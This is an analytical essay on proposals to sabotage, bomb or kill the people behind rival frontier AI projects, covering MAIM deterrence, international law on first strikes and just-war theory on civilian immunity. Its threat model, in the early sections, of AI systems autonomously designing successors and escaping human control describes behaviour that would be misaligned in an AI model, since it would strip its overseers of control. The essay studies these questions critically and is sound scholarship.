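# AI Researchers and Civilian Data Centers as Targets of Preventive Coercion

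## Preventive force against AI projects and the rules about targets

Preventive coercion is force or pressure that a state uses to stop a danger it expects but does not yet face. States have used it against nuclear programmes for decades. Since 2023, several writers have discussed or proposed using it against frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some fear that a state with a sufficiently advanced system would dominate every other state, while others fear that nobody could control such a system. The measures range from export controls to bombing, usually of data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies create and run AI models. Most of these buildings belong to private firms, and civilians work in them and depend on them. Iran has already struck some in the Gulf, in what The Intercept (2026) described as the first deliberate attack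 on private data centers in military history.

AI data centers do two kinds of computation. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model for users, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot a question. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a training cluster can hold more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation), and a single training run may soon draw a gigawatt, enough for a city. Inference takes about half the power of a training facility. But the same chips can often do both jobs, and operators are refitting many ordinary data centers to take a mix of processors. An attack that ends a training run may therefore also cut off service to people who knew nothing about the run.

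### What the proposals would have states attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known early proposal for preventive force against AI projects in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. He believes that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if it were built with present methods. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) asked governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, set a limit that would fall over time on the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every GPU sold. Militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

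The target in that much-quoted sentence is a building. Yudkowsky did not propose attacking the engineers, and his plan does not require it because it works by controlling chips.

Critics nonetheless accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. In a Twitter reply reproduced in the forum comment *Eliezer had a response on twitter*, he said that he had called for law and treaty and had been frank about the force they would require. He allowed that people could argue this was too much force. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* raised a sharper objection, pointing out that the airstrike sentence concerns countries outside the agreement. Bombing a state that never signed a treaty is hard to describe as enforcing the treaty, and it would need a justification other than that state's consent.

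Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, proposes keeping the expensive chips that grow and run large AIs in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. He acknowledges that this involves force, but wants it to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", in contrast to individual outbursts of violence. He also gives a practical reason for leaving individuals alone, which is that stopping any single company, researcher or national data center would not change the overall course of AI development. The point about avoidability is a good one for governments, because they can decline to build the cluster. It is weaker for a night-shift technician or a clinic that rents computing time in the same building, since they did not make that decision and may never hear of the warning.

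In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case for extinction risk to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare's reviewer found the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven. The lack of proof seriously weakens any justification for bombing that relies on the thesis, but a government could still believe it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the March 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so both would hold back. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which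 each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The sabotage they describe escalates from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying the hardware.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. A state that started one might rapidly reach superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and might then be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Or it might lose control of the result, endangering allies and enemies alike. They therefore regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. They say such projects are vulnerable because they have huge data centers, lax information security and fragile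 chip supply chains. They do not suggest attacking the people who design the models.

The red line makes it hard to divide a data center into a dangerous half and a harmless one. AI systems doing research are models being run, and running a model is inference. Training therefore cannot be classed as the data center's military use and inference as its civilian use, because the same kind of computation could answer a schoolchild's question or advance recursive self-improvement.

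In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages saying that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Here too the targets are systems and buildings. The French trade site Developpez reports, in *Un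 ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, that Stokes regards strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between nuclear powers. He also said that striking them for how China "might or might not" use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". The first objection would apply to an attack on almost anything in China. The second concerns the data center itself, which an attacker would have to treat as a weapon based on a forecast of its use.

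Stokes's own analysis partly supports Hartung. CNAS does not assume that AGI automatically brings dominance. A state would still have to use the technology in ways that worked and cost less than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. If that is right, a rival's success is less urgent than the MAIM argument requires, and there may be time to respond after AGI arrives.

### Doubts about whether sabotage would work

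Most of the published criticism of MAIM is strategic. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared it with nuclear deterrence and found most of the stabilising conditions missing or uncertain. AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival can keep going a little further without crossing a line as obvious as a nuclear launch. They add that outsiders may be unable to tell how capable or threatening a project is, even when it proceeds in the open. An attack might also fail to stop the project, since the owner can rebuild a data center or move training elsewhere. It might also lead to escalation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

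Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. They also expect a recursion to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and act. They think the danger of escalation comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. To reduce it, they propose graduated responses, inspections and talks about red lines.

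The reply is reasonable about deterrence, where ambiguity is meant to make a rival cautious. It helps much less once a government has to choose a target, because the government must then know what a particular facility is doing, which is what Wildeford and Delaney think it would know least about. Their point about rebuilding also matters, because the less a strike on hardware achieves, the weaker the case for the civilian harm it causes, and the stronger the temptation to attack what a rival cannot quickly replace, which may be its experts.

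States might end up sabotaging each other anyway. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China, in its simplest form, as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth in the model, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. This result depends on the payoffs the modeller chose, and it has no bearing on whether sabotage would be right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that states make themselves resilient enough to ride out the arrival of AGI instead of trying to restrict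 its progress.

### From sanctions to killing

Delaney later broke the MAIM argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each. For simplicity, he cast the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he noted that the roles could be reversed. He gave about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Given that, he put the chance of Chinese attacks delaying American AI by at least six months at about 60%. Given both, he put the chance of the United States backing down at about 60%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 25% chance that all three claims hold. The first two alone imply about a 42% chance of serious sabotage in this scenario. These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes in them would change the results considerably.

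Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also ranks the actions China might take, from mildest to most severe. The list includes assassinating leading AI researchers, as a possibility rather than a recommendation. Delaney drew the list partly from "Superintelligence Strategy" and partly from his own thinking, and he expects each step to be much less likely than the milder ones before it. The table combines his measures with those the other writers discuss.

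| Measure | What it acts on | Who discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export controls | Trade, finance, chips | Delaney |
| Theft of a model | Files | CNAS; Wildeford and Delaney |
| Cyberattack | Training runs, data center systems | Hendrycks and Khoja; Delaney; Stokes, in Wilkins |
| Covert physical sabotage | Equipment and connections | Delaney; Stokes, in Wilkins |
| Killing researchers | People | Delaney |
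| Conventional bombing | Data centers, power supply | Yudkowsky; Hendrycks and Khoja; Delaney; Stokes, in Wilkins |
| Nuclear attack | AI infrastructure, or electronics across a continent | Delaney |

Theft belongs in the table because it can serve the same end as sabotage. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, observed that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) narrows the gap between rivals, and so arguably counts as the kind of attack MAIM involves. Theft is also one of the few measures in the table that need not hurt anyone.

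Delaney ranks killing researchers below conventional missile strikes. This is plausible as a ranking of how likely each act is to start a major war, because a state can deny a murder more easily than a missile strike. Ranking the same acts by their effect on civilians may well change the order, since destroying an empty hall of military computers with a missile wrongs fewer people than a single murder does. The strategists' "escalation ladder" is therefore useful for predicting a rival's reaction but a poor guide to which acts are permissible.

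Even proposals that name only buildings as targets raise questions about people, because technicians and guards work inside data centers and a bomb could kill them too. Delaney suggests to those who favour MAIM that data centers be built in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear development, and the wider campaign against that programme has included the killing of scientists. They do not endorse the killings, but a government that took the campaign as its model would find a precedent for them as well as for sabotage.

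### Prevention and preemption

Preemption is force against an attack that is about to happen, while prevention is force against a more distant danger that may never arrive. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the Israeli border, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. The usual example of prevention is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981, well before Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council condemned that bombing. Lawyers who accept any right to strike first generally limit it to threats so immediate that they leave no time for other means.

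Writers on AI often blur preemption and prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and expect states to see a rival's superintelligence project as an "imminent threat", but the comparison with Iran is to a case of prevention, and most of what they propose is also preventive. A recursion that takes months or years to produce results is not imminent in the ordinary sense, especially if rivals would have plenty of time to respond, as Hendrycks and Khoja say.

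Advocates of striking AI projects can argue that if superintelligence would put its owner beyond the reach of any later defence, the last moment when force could help may come long before any attack. This is the best reason for treating some prevention like preemption. But a declining power could give the same reason for attacking almost any rising one, and the argument depends on forecasts about technology that CNAS, for one, does not share. Strikes on AI projects before an attack is imminent are still prevention, even if their advocates call them something else.

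### Whether to use force, and against whom

Even a sound claim of self-defence settles only whether a state may use force at all (*jus ad bellum*). Philosophers and lawyers treat whom and what the force may strike as a separate question (*jus in bello*). A country fighting off an invasion commits a war crime if it shells a market, while a pilot may hit a military target even in a war that the pilot's government had no right to start. When Hendrycks and Khoja write that threatening sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable", they are comparing the response with the rival's bid for power, which is a matter of *jus ad bellum*. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't establish whether a given researcher or building was a permissible target.

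The basic rule about targets is discrimination, which lawyers call distinction. An attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it really helps the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring the attacker a definite military gain. Many data centers would be dual-use objects, serving both military and civilian purposes.

Noncombatant immunity is the part of the principle of discrimination that protects people. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however useful their deaths would be. In law, civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Moral philosophers say a person is liable to attack if they have, through their own conduct, lost the right not to be attacked.

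When an attack on a military target may also kill civilians, the rule of proportionality applies. The incidental civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. This meaning of proportionality is narrower than the everyday one and the one Hendrycks and Khoja use. It weighs the harm against the advantage from the particular attack, so the size of the rival's ambitions does not enter the comparison directly.

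These rules go with a duty to take precautions in attack. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify that the target is what it seems to be and to choose means that spare civilians.

Suppose that two states are at war and that one of them owns a data center with two halls. In the first hall, a company trains a model that plans operations for the army. The second runs hospital records and a public chatbot. Forty technicians run the site, and the researchers who designed the model live in a town an hour away. Under the principle of discrimination, the enemy must establish that the first hall, or the site as a whole, is a military objective. Under proportionality, it must count the technicians it expects to kill, though it is disputed how far it must also count patients whose records are lost. If a cyber operation could stop the first hall alone as effectively as a bomb, the duty of precaution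 favours the cyber operation. To attack the researchers at home, the enemy would need to show separately that they had lost their immunity, and the model's military value is not enough to show this.

In this example the two states are already at war, and these rules were written for armed conflict. The AI proposals mostly concern peacetime strikes on a country that has not attacked anyone.

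## Whether wartime targeting rules apply before a war

Soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy soldiers who are asleep, on leave or far from the front. They may also cause some civilian deaths, if they respect proportionality and take precautions. These permissions come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. They do not exist before a conflict starts, when a state that wants to kill someone abroad is subject to human rights law, which is far stricter.

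Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary taking of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, wrote in *General comment No. 36* (2018) that a state may kill intentionally only where this is "strictly necessary in order to protect life from an imminent threat". Preventive killing fails that test almost by definition, because it responds to a threat that is not yet imminent, such as an engineer's work that might produce a weapon in two years.

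The committee thinks this duty extends to people abroad whose lives a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. Many governments disagree, holding that a state must have some physical control before its human rights obligations apply, as the international lawyer Eliav Lieblich noted in Just Security's *Targeted Killing of General Soleimani*.

### The first shot

An armed conflict can begin without a declaration of war. In the Tadić case, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an international armed conflict exists whenever there is "resort to armed force between States". Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, writes in *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and much of the literature set the threshold very low. Under that threshold,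 one missile can start a conflict. Zwanenburg adds that some commentators would disregard trivial uses of force.

It is less obvious which law governs that missile. On the dominant "first shot" view, the law of armed conflict already applies to it. Kevin Jon Heller, who rejects this view, tested it with an invented case in *A Hypothetical About the Beginning of IAC* (Opinio Juris, 2020). A general in one state has been directing terrorist attacks on another. The victim state finds him on holiday in a third country, gets that country's consent, and kills him with a drone strike while he sleeps on a beach. The strike also kills his wife, his two children and three hotel guests.

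Heller thinks the strike is almost certainly lawful under the law of armed conflict, because the general is a soldier and a reasonable commander would probably not find the six other deaths excessive. He thinks it is almost certainly unlawful under human rights law, because the general was asleep and out of contact with his forces, and the attacker would need a separate justification for killing each bystander. Heller would apply human rights law to the first shot and the law of armed conflict to every later one. Otherwise, he argues, a state could hardly ever violate a foreign soldier's right to life by killing him, because the killing itself would trigger the rules that allow it. He admits that he is an outlier and has not fully worked out the position.

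The arguments against him are strong. Aurel Sari points out in Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026) that an attacker must verify a target before dropping the bomb, so the duty of precaution has to exist before the first explosion. Lieblich worries that if the law of armed conflict did not cover a first strike, governments that deny having human rights obligations abroad could claim that no law protected the victims. Prosecutors also could not charge the killing of civilians as a war crime. The applicable law cannot depend on whether the other side shoots back, since the attacker has to know the rules beforehand.

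Opinio Juris' *Soleimani and Targeted Killings of Enemy Combatants* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the first shot triggers only the protective parts of the law of armed conflict. This would address both concerns, but the protective and permissive parts are hard to separate. The rule of proportionality, for instance, both limits civilian deaths and permits some.

The first-shot view, that wartime targeting rules apply from the first strike, matters less for a civilian researcher than for a general, because civilians keep their immunity in wartime. In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann apply this view to Israel's attack on Iran of 13 June 2025 and still conclude that the nuclear scientists it killed were protected civilians.

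Whether wartime rules apply makes a much bigger difference to people near a target. Human rights law rarely excuses a state for killing bystanders it expected to kill. In a reply to Heller's post, Marko Milanovic cited an exception, the Finogenov case at the European Court of Human Rights. Russian forces had used gas to end a hostage siege and must have known that some hostages would die. But they were trying to rescue people in immediate danger, and a state planning to bomb a data center in peacetime could not claim to be rescuing the technicians inside. Once the law of armed conflict applies, the proportionality rule may allow the technicians' deaths, provided that the data center is a military objective.

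### Were Israel and Iran already at war?

The first-shot view is unnecessary if a conflict is already under way. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argued that Israel and Iran were already in one. Armed groups backed by Iran had been fighting Israel since October 2023. Iran had fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024, Israel had struck back both times, and Iranian leaders kept threatening further attacks. Under the ICRC's test, a conflict ends when "the likelihood of the resumption of hostilities can reasonably be discarded", and Cohen and Shany found it hard to say that this test had been met.

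Zwanenburg doubts that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict before 13 June. They had not exchanged fire for more than six months, and he thinks that calling such a period an armed conflict sets the bar too low. He also found no conclusive evidence that Iran had overall control of the armed groups, which would be necessary for their wars with Israel to count as Iran's own. Milanovic, whom Cohen and Shany quote, objected that Israeli leaders had described Israel's purpose as stopping a future nuclear attack, which does not sound like a response to a current attack.

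Zwanenburg's argument is stronger, because the ICRC's test, read literally, would keep many pairs of hostile states permanently at war. Avraham Russell Shalev comes close to accepting that result in Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel’s Strikes in Iran* (2025), which dates the conflict from April 2024 at the latest and arguably from Iran's revolution in 1979. If it began in 1979, wartime rules would have covered every covert killing between then and April 2024, including those in years when the two armies never fought each other.

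Shalev also argues that Israel needed no new claim of self-defence because the conflict was ongoing. Cohen and Shany do not go that far, because they think a state must show throughout the fighting that its force is necessary and proportionate to its defensive aims.

Israel used the argument again after it and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's official position was that the strike took place "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict". Cohen and Shany, by then less convinced, noted in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* that the ceasefire of June 2025 had ended the direct hostilities. The argument would be weaker still for an American strike on a Chinese AI project, or the reverse, because those two countries have not recently exchanged fire, so the attacker would have to rely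 on the first-shot view.

### Gaining wartime permissions by attacking

On that view, a state can give itself wartime permissions by starting a war. A reader of one essay on Khamenei's death complained that "any assassination would be legal, as long as sufficient overkill was used".

The usual reply is that an attack on lawful targets can still be illegal as a whole. In Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?*, Michael Schmitt and Milanovic concluded that most of the Iranian leaders killed in 2026 were probably, or at least arguably, lawful targets. They also thought that the United States and Israel had plainly violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and that choosing lawful targets did not remedy that violation.

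That reply is correct, but it may not deter anyone. Heller observes that, on the first-shot view, the people who killed the general in his example committed no crime, because they chose a lawful target and had a soldier's immunity from prosecution. The attacking state remains responsible for its unlawful war, but other states might not hold it accountable. Cohen and Shany describe a broad consensus among international lawyers that the 2026 attack was illegal. Canada and Australia still supported the attack within hours, and Germany and Japan declined to judge its legality.

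Other lawyers rely on the fact that the rules bind both sides equally. Sari counts this among the law's greatest assets, since enemies who disagree about who started a war can still agree on what neither may do. It also means that a state that invents a loose rule can be attacked under it. Schmitt and Milanovic consider whether an attacker could treat civilian leaders as participants in hostilities because they would almost certainly be making military decisions within minutes of the first strike. They call the idea novel but not unreasonable, and add that it would equally support a surprise strike on an American president or an Israeli prime minister. A similar rule for engineers would expose those in Silicon Valley to attack as much as those in Beijing.

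The Human Rights Committee takes a more radical view: a state that kills people through aggression automatically violates their right to life, even if the law of armed conflict permits the killing. Lieblich prefers this to Heller's solution because it protects the victims without taking away soldiers' immunity. Heller objects that the committee stated the idea in a single sentence without explaining it, and that no state practice supports it. If states did accept it, starting a war would no longer free an aggressor from responsibility for the people it killed.

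### Assassination

Newspapers usually call such killings assassinations. Margot Donzé points out in Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026) that general international law does not define the word. The best-known ban, US Executive Order 12333, forbids US government employees to engage in political assassination. It binds only the United States, and many scholars read it narrowly. Some treaties and customary rules protect heads of state and other leaders, mainly when they are abroad, but these rules would not protect an engineer at home.

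Schmitt and Milanovic think the word "assassination" misleads because it directs attention to the victim's prominence or to the attacker's having singled out one person by name. Neither makes a killing unlawful in wartime. The nearest wartime offence is treacherous killing, which typically involves abusing an enemy's trust in the protections of the law, for example by pretending to surrender. Otherwise an army may attack a named officer as freely as an anonymous one, but it may not attack a civilian, whether named or anonymous.

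Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta defend the word "assassination" in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026). They define a norm as a shared expectation that brings stigma on states that break it, and accept that it needs no specific treaty rule. They argue that when the United States began to speak of "targeted killing" after 2001, it described these acts in the language of war and made them easier to repeat, and that states now kill scientists and journalists as well as suspected terrorists. Their warning is fair, because the newer term can suggest that a conflict exists when nobody has shown that it does. But calling a killing an assassination doesn't settle whether it is lawful either. In peacetime, killing a foreign engineer is unlawful because it violates the right to life and another state's sovereignty.

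### War, policing or something between

Moral philosophers face a similar choice of rules. In a preface to his book *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer called for a theory of *jus ad vim*, the just use of force short of war, such as no-fly zones, pinpoint strikes and CIA operations. He rejected preventive war but thought "preventive force" could be justified against a brutal regime that had attacked or murdered people before and might do so again.

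Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun took up the project in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*. They accept that limited force usually does less damage than war, and does it more predictably, but they worry that governments will therefore use it too readily. They argue that with drones, killing suspected terrorists became the default tactic, and officials stopped asking whether each strike was a last resort. They adapt the traditional criteria for going to war and add a new one, the probability of escalation. Under this criterion, Hartung's warning about escalation would count heavily against strikes on Chinese data centers.

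Ford's *Jus ad Vim and the Just Use of Lethal Force-Short-of-War* focuses on killing and argues for rules between those for soldiers and those for police. Under these rules, the target must be "a culpable unjust threat", and the attacker needs stronger evidence of this than war requires. For each operation, the attacker must also show that arrest or another non-lethal option was unavailable or unacceptably risky. Ford would allow no foreseeable bystander deaths, or at most those that people would accept in a police operation.

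An AI engineer fits these conditions poorly. Even if a government has a record of killing people unjustly, its engineers may have had no part in those killings, and a researcher at a private laboratory may have no connection to the government. Policing is also a poor model for killing such people, because they have probably committed no crime for which anyone could arrest them.

In *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, Rosen doubts that limited force needs its own moral code, because defenders of such a code do not explain why a smaller scale of violence should change the rules about whom one may harm, and because a government may wrongly choose the rules of war in borderline cases. The objection is a good one, since scale affects how much harm an attack does and how likely it is to spread, but is not evidence of what the targeted person has done.

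### One engineer at three moments

Suppose state A fears a military AI project in state B. One of the project's engineers is a civilian employed by a private company.

First, suppose A's agents kill the researcher covertly in peacetime. Human rights law forbids this, and B may try the agents for murder. A might reply that the killing itself began an armed conflict. Lieblich leaves open whether a covert killing counts as military action, but even if it does, the argument would help A only if she were an officer in B's army. Otherwise she would still be a civilian, and she could hardly have been taking part in hostilities that had not yet begun.

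If A kills her in the first hour of an air campaign by aiming a missile at her home, the first-shot view makes her death a probable war crime. On Heller's view, human rights law governs only if that missile was the first one fired, and A could avoid that by hitting a radar station a minute earlier. His rule therefore restrains a lone killing much better than a bombing campaign. If she instead dies during the campaign while working in a data center that is a military objective, her death may be lawful incidental harm, although the same explosion would have violated her right to life if it had been an isolated act of sabotage in peacetime.

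By the third week of bombing, everyone agrees that the law of armed conflict applies. A can now at least argue that the researcher is taking a direct part in hostilities, for instance if she spends her days adjusting the model for B's current operations. That argument would depend on a change in what she does. If she is only continuing her prewar research, A has no new reason to think she has lost her right to life.

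## Why civilians may not be attacked

The law of armed conflict protects a civilian engineer until she takes a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers can apply that rule without agreeing on why it exists. But a government that wants to kill her before any war has begun needs an exception, which is hard to judge without knowing the rule's purpose.

Philosophers have offered at least five explanations of why civilians may not be attacked. All of them imply that a baby may not be attacked, but they differ about people whose work helps an army. Suppose that a state has invaded its neighbour without justification, and that three unarmed civilians in the invading state do such work. A farmer grows wheat and sells most of it to the army. A worker fills artillery shells in a factory. A designer at a private company is developing a guided shell that the army expects to receive in two years.

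Most of the dispute is about liability to attack. Attacking a liable person does not wrong them, but being liable is different from deserving to die. A war criminal who retired years ago may deserve punishment, but he no longer threatens anyone, so killing him would not be self-defence. Even against a liable person, a defender normally has to show that force is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Some philosophers would also allow killing a person who is not liable if doing so prevents something far worse, but they accept that the killing wrongs the victim.

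### Harming and not harming

In *War and Murder*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1961) defined murder as the deliberate killing of the innocent. Since no court has pronounced an enemy guilty in wartime, she based innocence on what people are doing. They are non-innocent if they are engaged in "an objectively unjust proceeding" that the attacker has a right to make his concern, most often an attack on him. The attacker may target them, their supply lines and their armament factories. In her view, people who grow crops or make clothes remain innocent even when their survival gets in his way, and deliberately killing them is murder whatever it would achieve.

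Anscombe did not object to striking first. She thought the modern idea of aggression was a bad one, and wrote that "the only question is, who is in the right". A defender of preventive coercion could therefore quote her in part, but she also requires that the people under attack already be engaged in the injustice, and that it really be an injustice. The attacker's sincere belief is not enough, since she remarks that nations constantly and wrongly think themselves in the right. Under her definition, a worker who fills shells for the invaded country is innocent even though her shells kill people, because she is doing nothing unjust.

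In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel adopted much of Anscombe's view but left justice out of the definition of "innocent", which he took to mean "currently harmless". By this definition, a hairdresser who supports the government's evil policies is innocent, but a conscript driving a tank towards you is not, even if he does it with deep regret.

Nagel argues that attacking civilians is wrong because one must direct hostility at the person who provokes it and at whatever about that person provokes it. A candidate who blackmails an opponent over his wife's drinking is fighting dirty, because the drinking has nothing to do with why the opponent should lose. Similarly, you may shoot a man who is throwing grenades at you, but you may not shoot his wife and children to distract him. An army is a threat because it has arms and is using them. People who supply the arms contribute to that threat,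 but a farmer who feeds the soldiers serves needs they have as human beings, so killing him attacks the army through someone who is not part of what makes it dangerous.

He adds that children are not combatants merely because they may grow up to join the army, which is a plain objection to preventive killing. The designer differs somewhat from the child because she is already making a weapon. But her shell cannot hurt anyone for two years, so "currently harmless" describes her better than it describes the worker on the production line.

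Robert Fullinwider's *War and Innocence* (1975) tries to explain civilian immunity through ordinary self-defence. In his example, gangsters threaten Smith's family to force him to shoot at Jones, who cannot escape. Jones may shoot Smith, even though Smith is hardly to blame. He may not then shoot the gangsters standing nearby, though they are much more to blame, because Smith was the one attacking him and punishing the gangsters is not his role. Fullinwider thinks civilians are at worst in the gangsters' position, because soldiers pose the immediate threat however guilty the civilians are.

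Lawrence Alexander replied in *Self-defense and the killing of noncombatants* (1976) that the gangsters seem immune because Smith is already dead, so killing them would save nobody. If Jones could stop the shooting only by killing a gangster, self-defence would surely allow it. Alexander seems right about the gangsters, so the designer cannot be immune merely because someone or something else carries out the attack. But it doesn't follow that Jones may shoot anyone whose death would help. Nagel's principle still protects Smith's children because they contribute nothing to the threat.

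Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked, and that those who bear arms lose it because they endanger others. He thinks people often get this backwards by asking how someone earns immunity. The historian Marc Bloch, for example, writing about the French defeat of 1940, asked why age, health or profession should excuse anyone from the common danger. In Walzer's view, soldiers lose the right as a class. He discusses several men who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy who was taking a bath, smoking a cigarette or holding up his trousers. He thinks they acted kindly, but that shooting would have violated nobody's rights.

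Walzer puts workers in a tank factory partly inside the class of people who may be attacked, because they make what soldiers need to fight. He leaves out workers in a food-processing plant, even one that processes only army rations, because they make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live.

The munitions workers keep some protection. An enemy may attack them in the factory but not in their homes, and may not attack them even in the factory if it can stop their work, or seize or destroy what they make, in some other way without significant risk. Walzer compares them to merchant seamen who carry military supplies. As long as warships could stop and board a supply ship, they had no right to fire on a crew that submitted peacefully. Submarines could not safely surface to board a ship, and Walzer accepts that the crews then lost their protection. So the harm an enemy may do to a civilian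 worker depends partly on what weapons the enemy has. This is an uncomfortable result, but it also means that an enemy with less harmful means has to use them.

On Walzer's account, the farmer is immune and the shell worker is a possible target only during her shift. The designer belongs with the shell worker because only soldiers need what she makes. But the rule that limits attacks to the factory is hard to apply to her, since she can think about weapons anywhere. Walzer imagines a soldier who thinks only of the coming battle while he sits in his bath, and says that such a man would be making war there. He drops the idea because few soldiers are like that, but many designers do think about their work at home. If thinking about a weapon counted as making it, the designer would be a target in her own kitchen. Walzer's limit is better read as protecting the part of life that munitions workers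 share with everyone else, so it protects her at home too.

Walzer admits that his line may be too fine, and critics find it arbitrary. It makes a clerk asleep in barracks a target but not the newspaper editor who stirred up the war, and it counts a driver who delivers shells as a combatant but not the taxpayers who paid for them.

People who fight back are a worse problem for this account. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, by the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan, describes a villain who attacks you without any excuse but fails to overcome you. You fight back because he will otherwise kill you. If posing a threat were enough to lose one's rights, the villain could now kill you in self-defence. Walzer agrees that a bank robber has no right to shoot a guard who reaches for his gun, but he thinks war is different. Soldiers on both sides usually have little choice about fighting and believe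 in their country's cause, so he gives them equal permissions. That is a good reason to forgive an invading conscript, but it is much less clear why the people he is invading should lose any rights by resisting him.

### Responsibility for an unjust threat

McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) argues that people become liable to defensive force in war the same way they do in ordinary life, by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion are therefore not liable to attack, while soldiers who carry it out generally are. Civilians may also be liable if they bear enough responsibility. On this view, being a civilian does not itself make someone immune, but most civilians are immune because they bear too little responsibility for the threat.

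McMahan's exceptions include the United Fruit Company executives who helped persuade the Eisenhower administration to overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, after it nationalised some of the company's land. He thinks the executives bore more responsibility than the soldiers involved, and would have been liable to attack if killing them could have prevented the coup.

The designer fares worse here than under Walzer's rule. She knows what her shell is for, and she could probably find another job. Tomaselli, disputing Walzer's line, points out that weapons developers are not under military command or in the confusion of battle. They may therefore be freer than soldiers to refuse, and more culpable if they don't. The shell worker's responsibility depends partly on what other work there is in her town. The farmer knows that the army eats her wheat, but her share of responsibility is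 so small that killing her would be disproportionate. If all three lived in the invaded country instead, none of them would be liable.

This account is demanding for anyone who acts on a forecast, because people are liable to attack only if they are responsible for a threat that really is unjust. If a government kills a designer because it wrongly expects her country to attack, it wrongs her, because she had kept all her rights. This is true even if the government had good intelligence and has an excuse.

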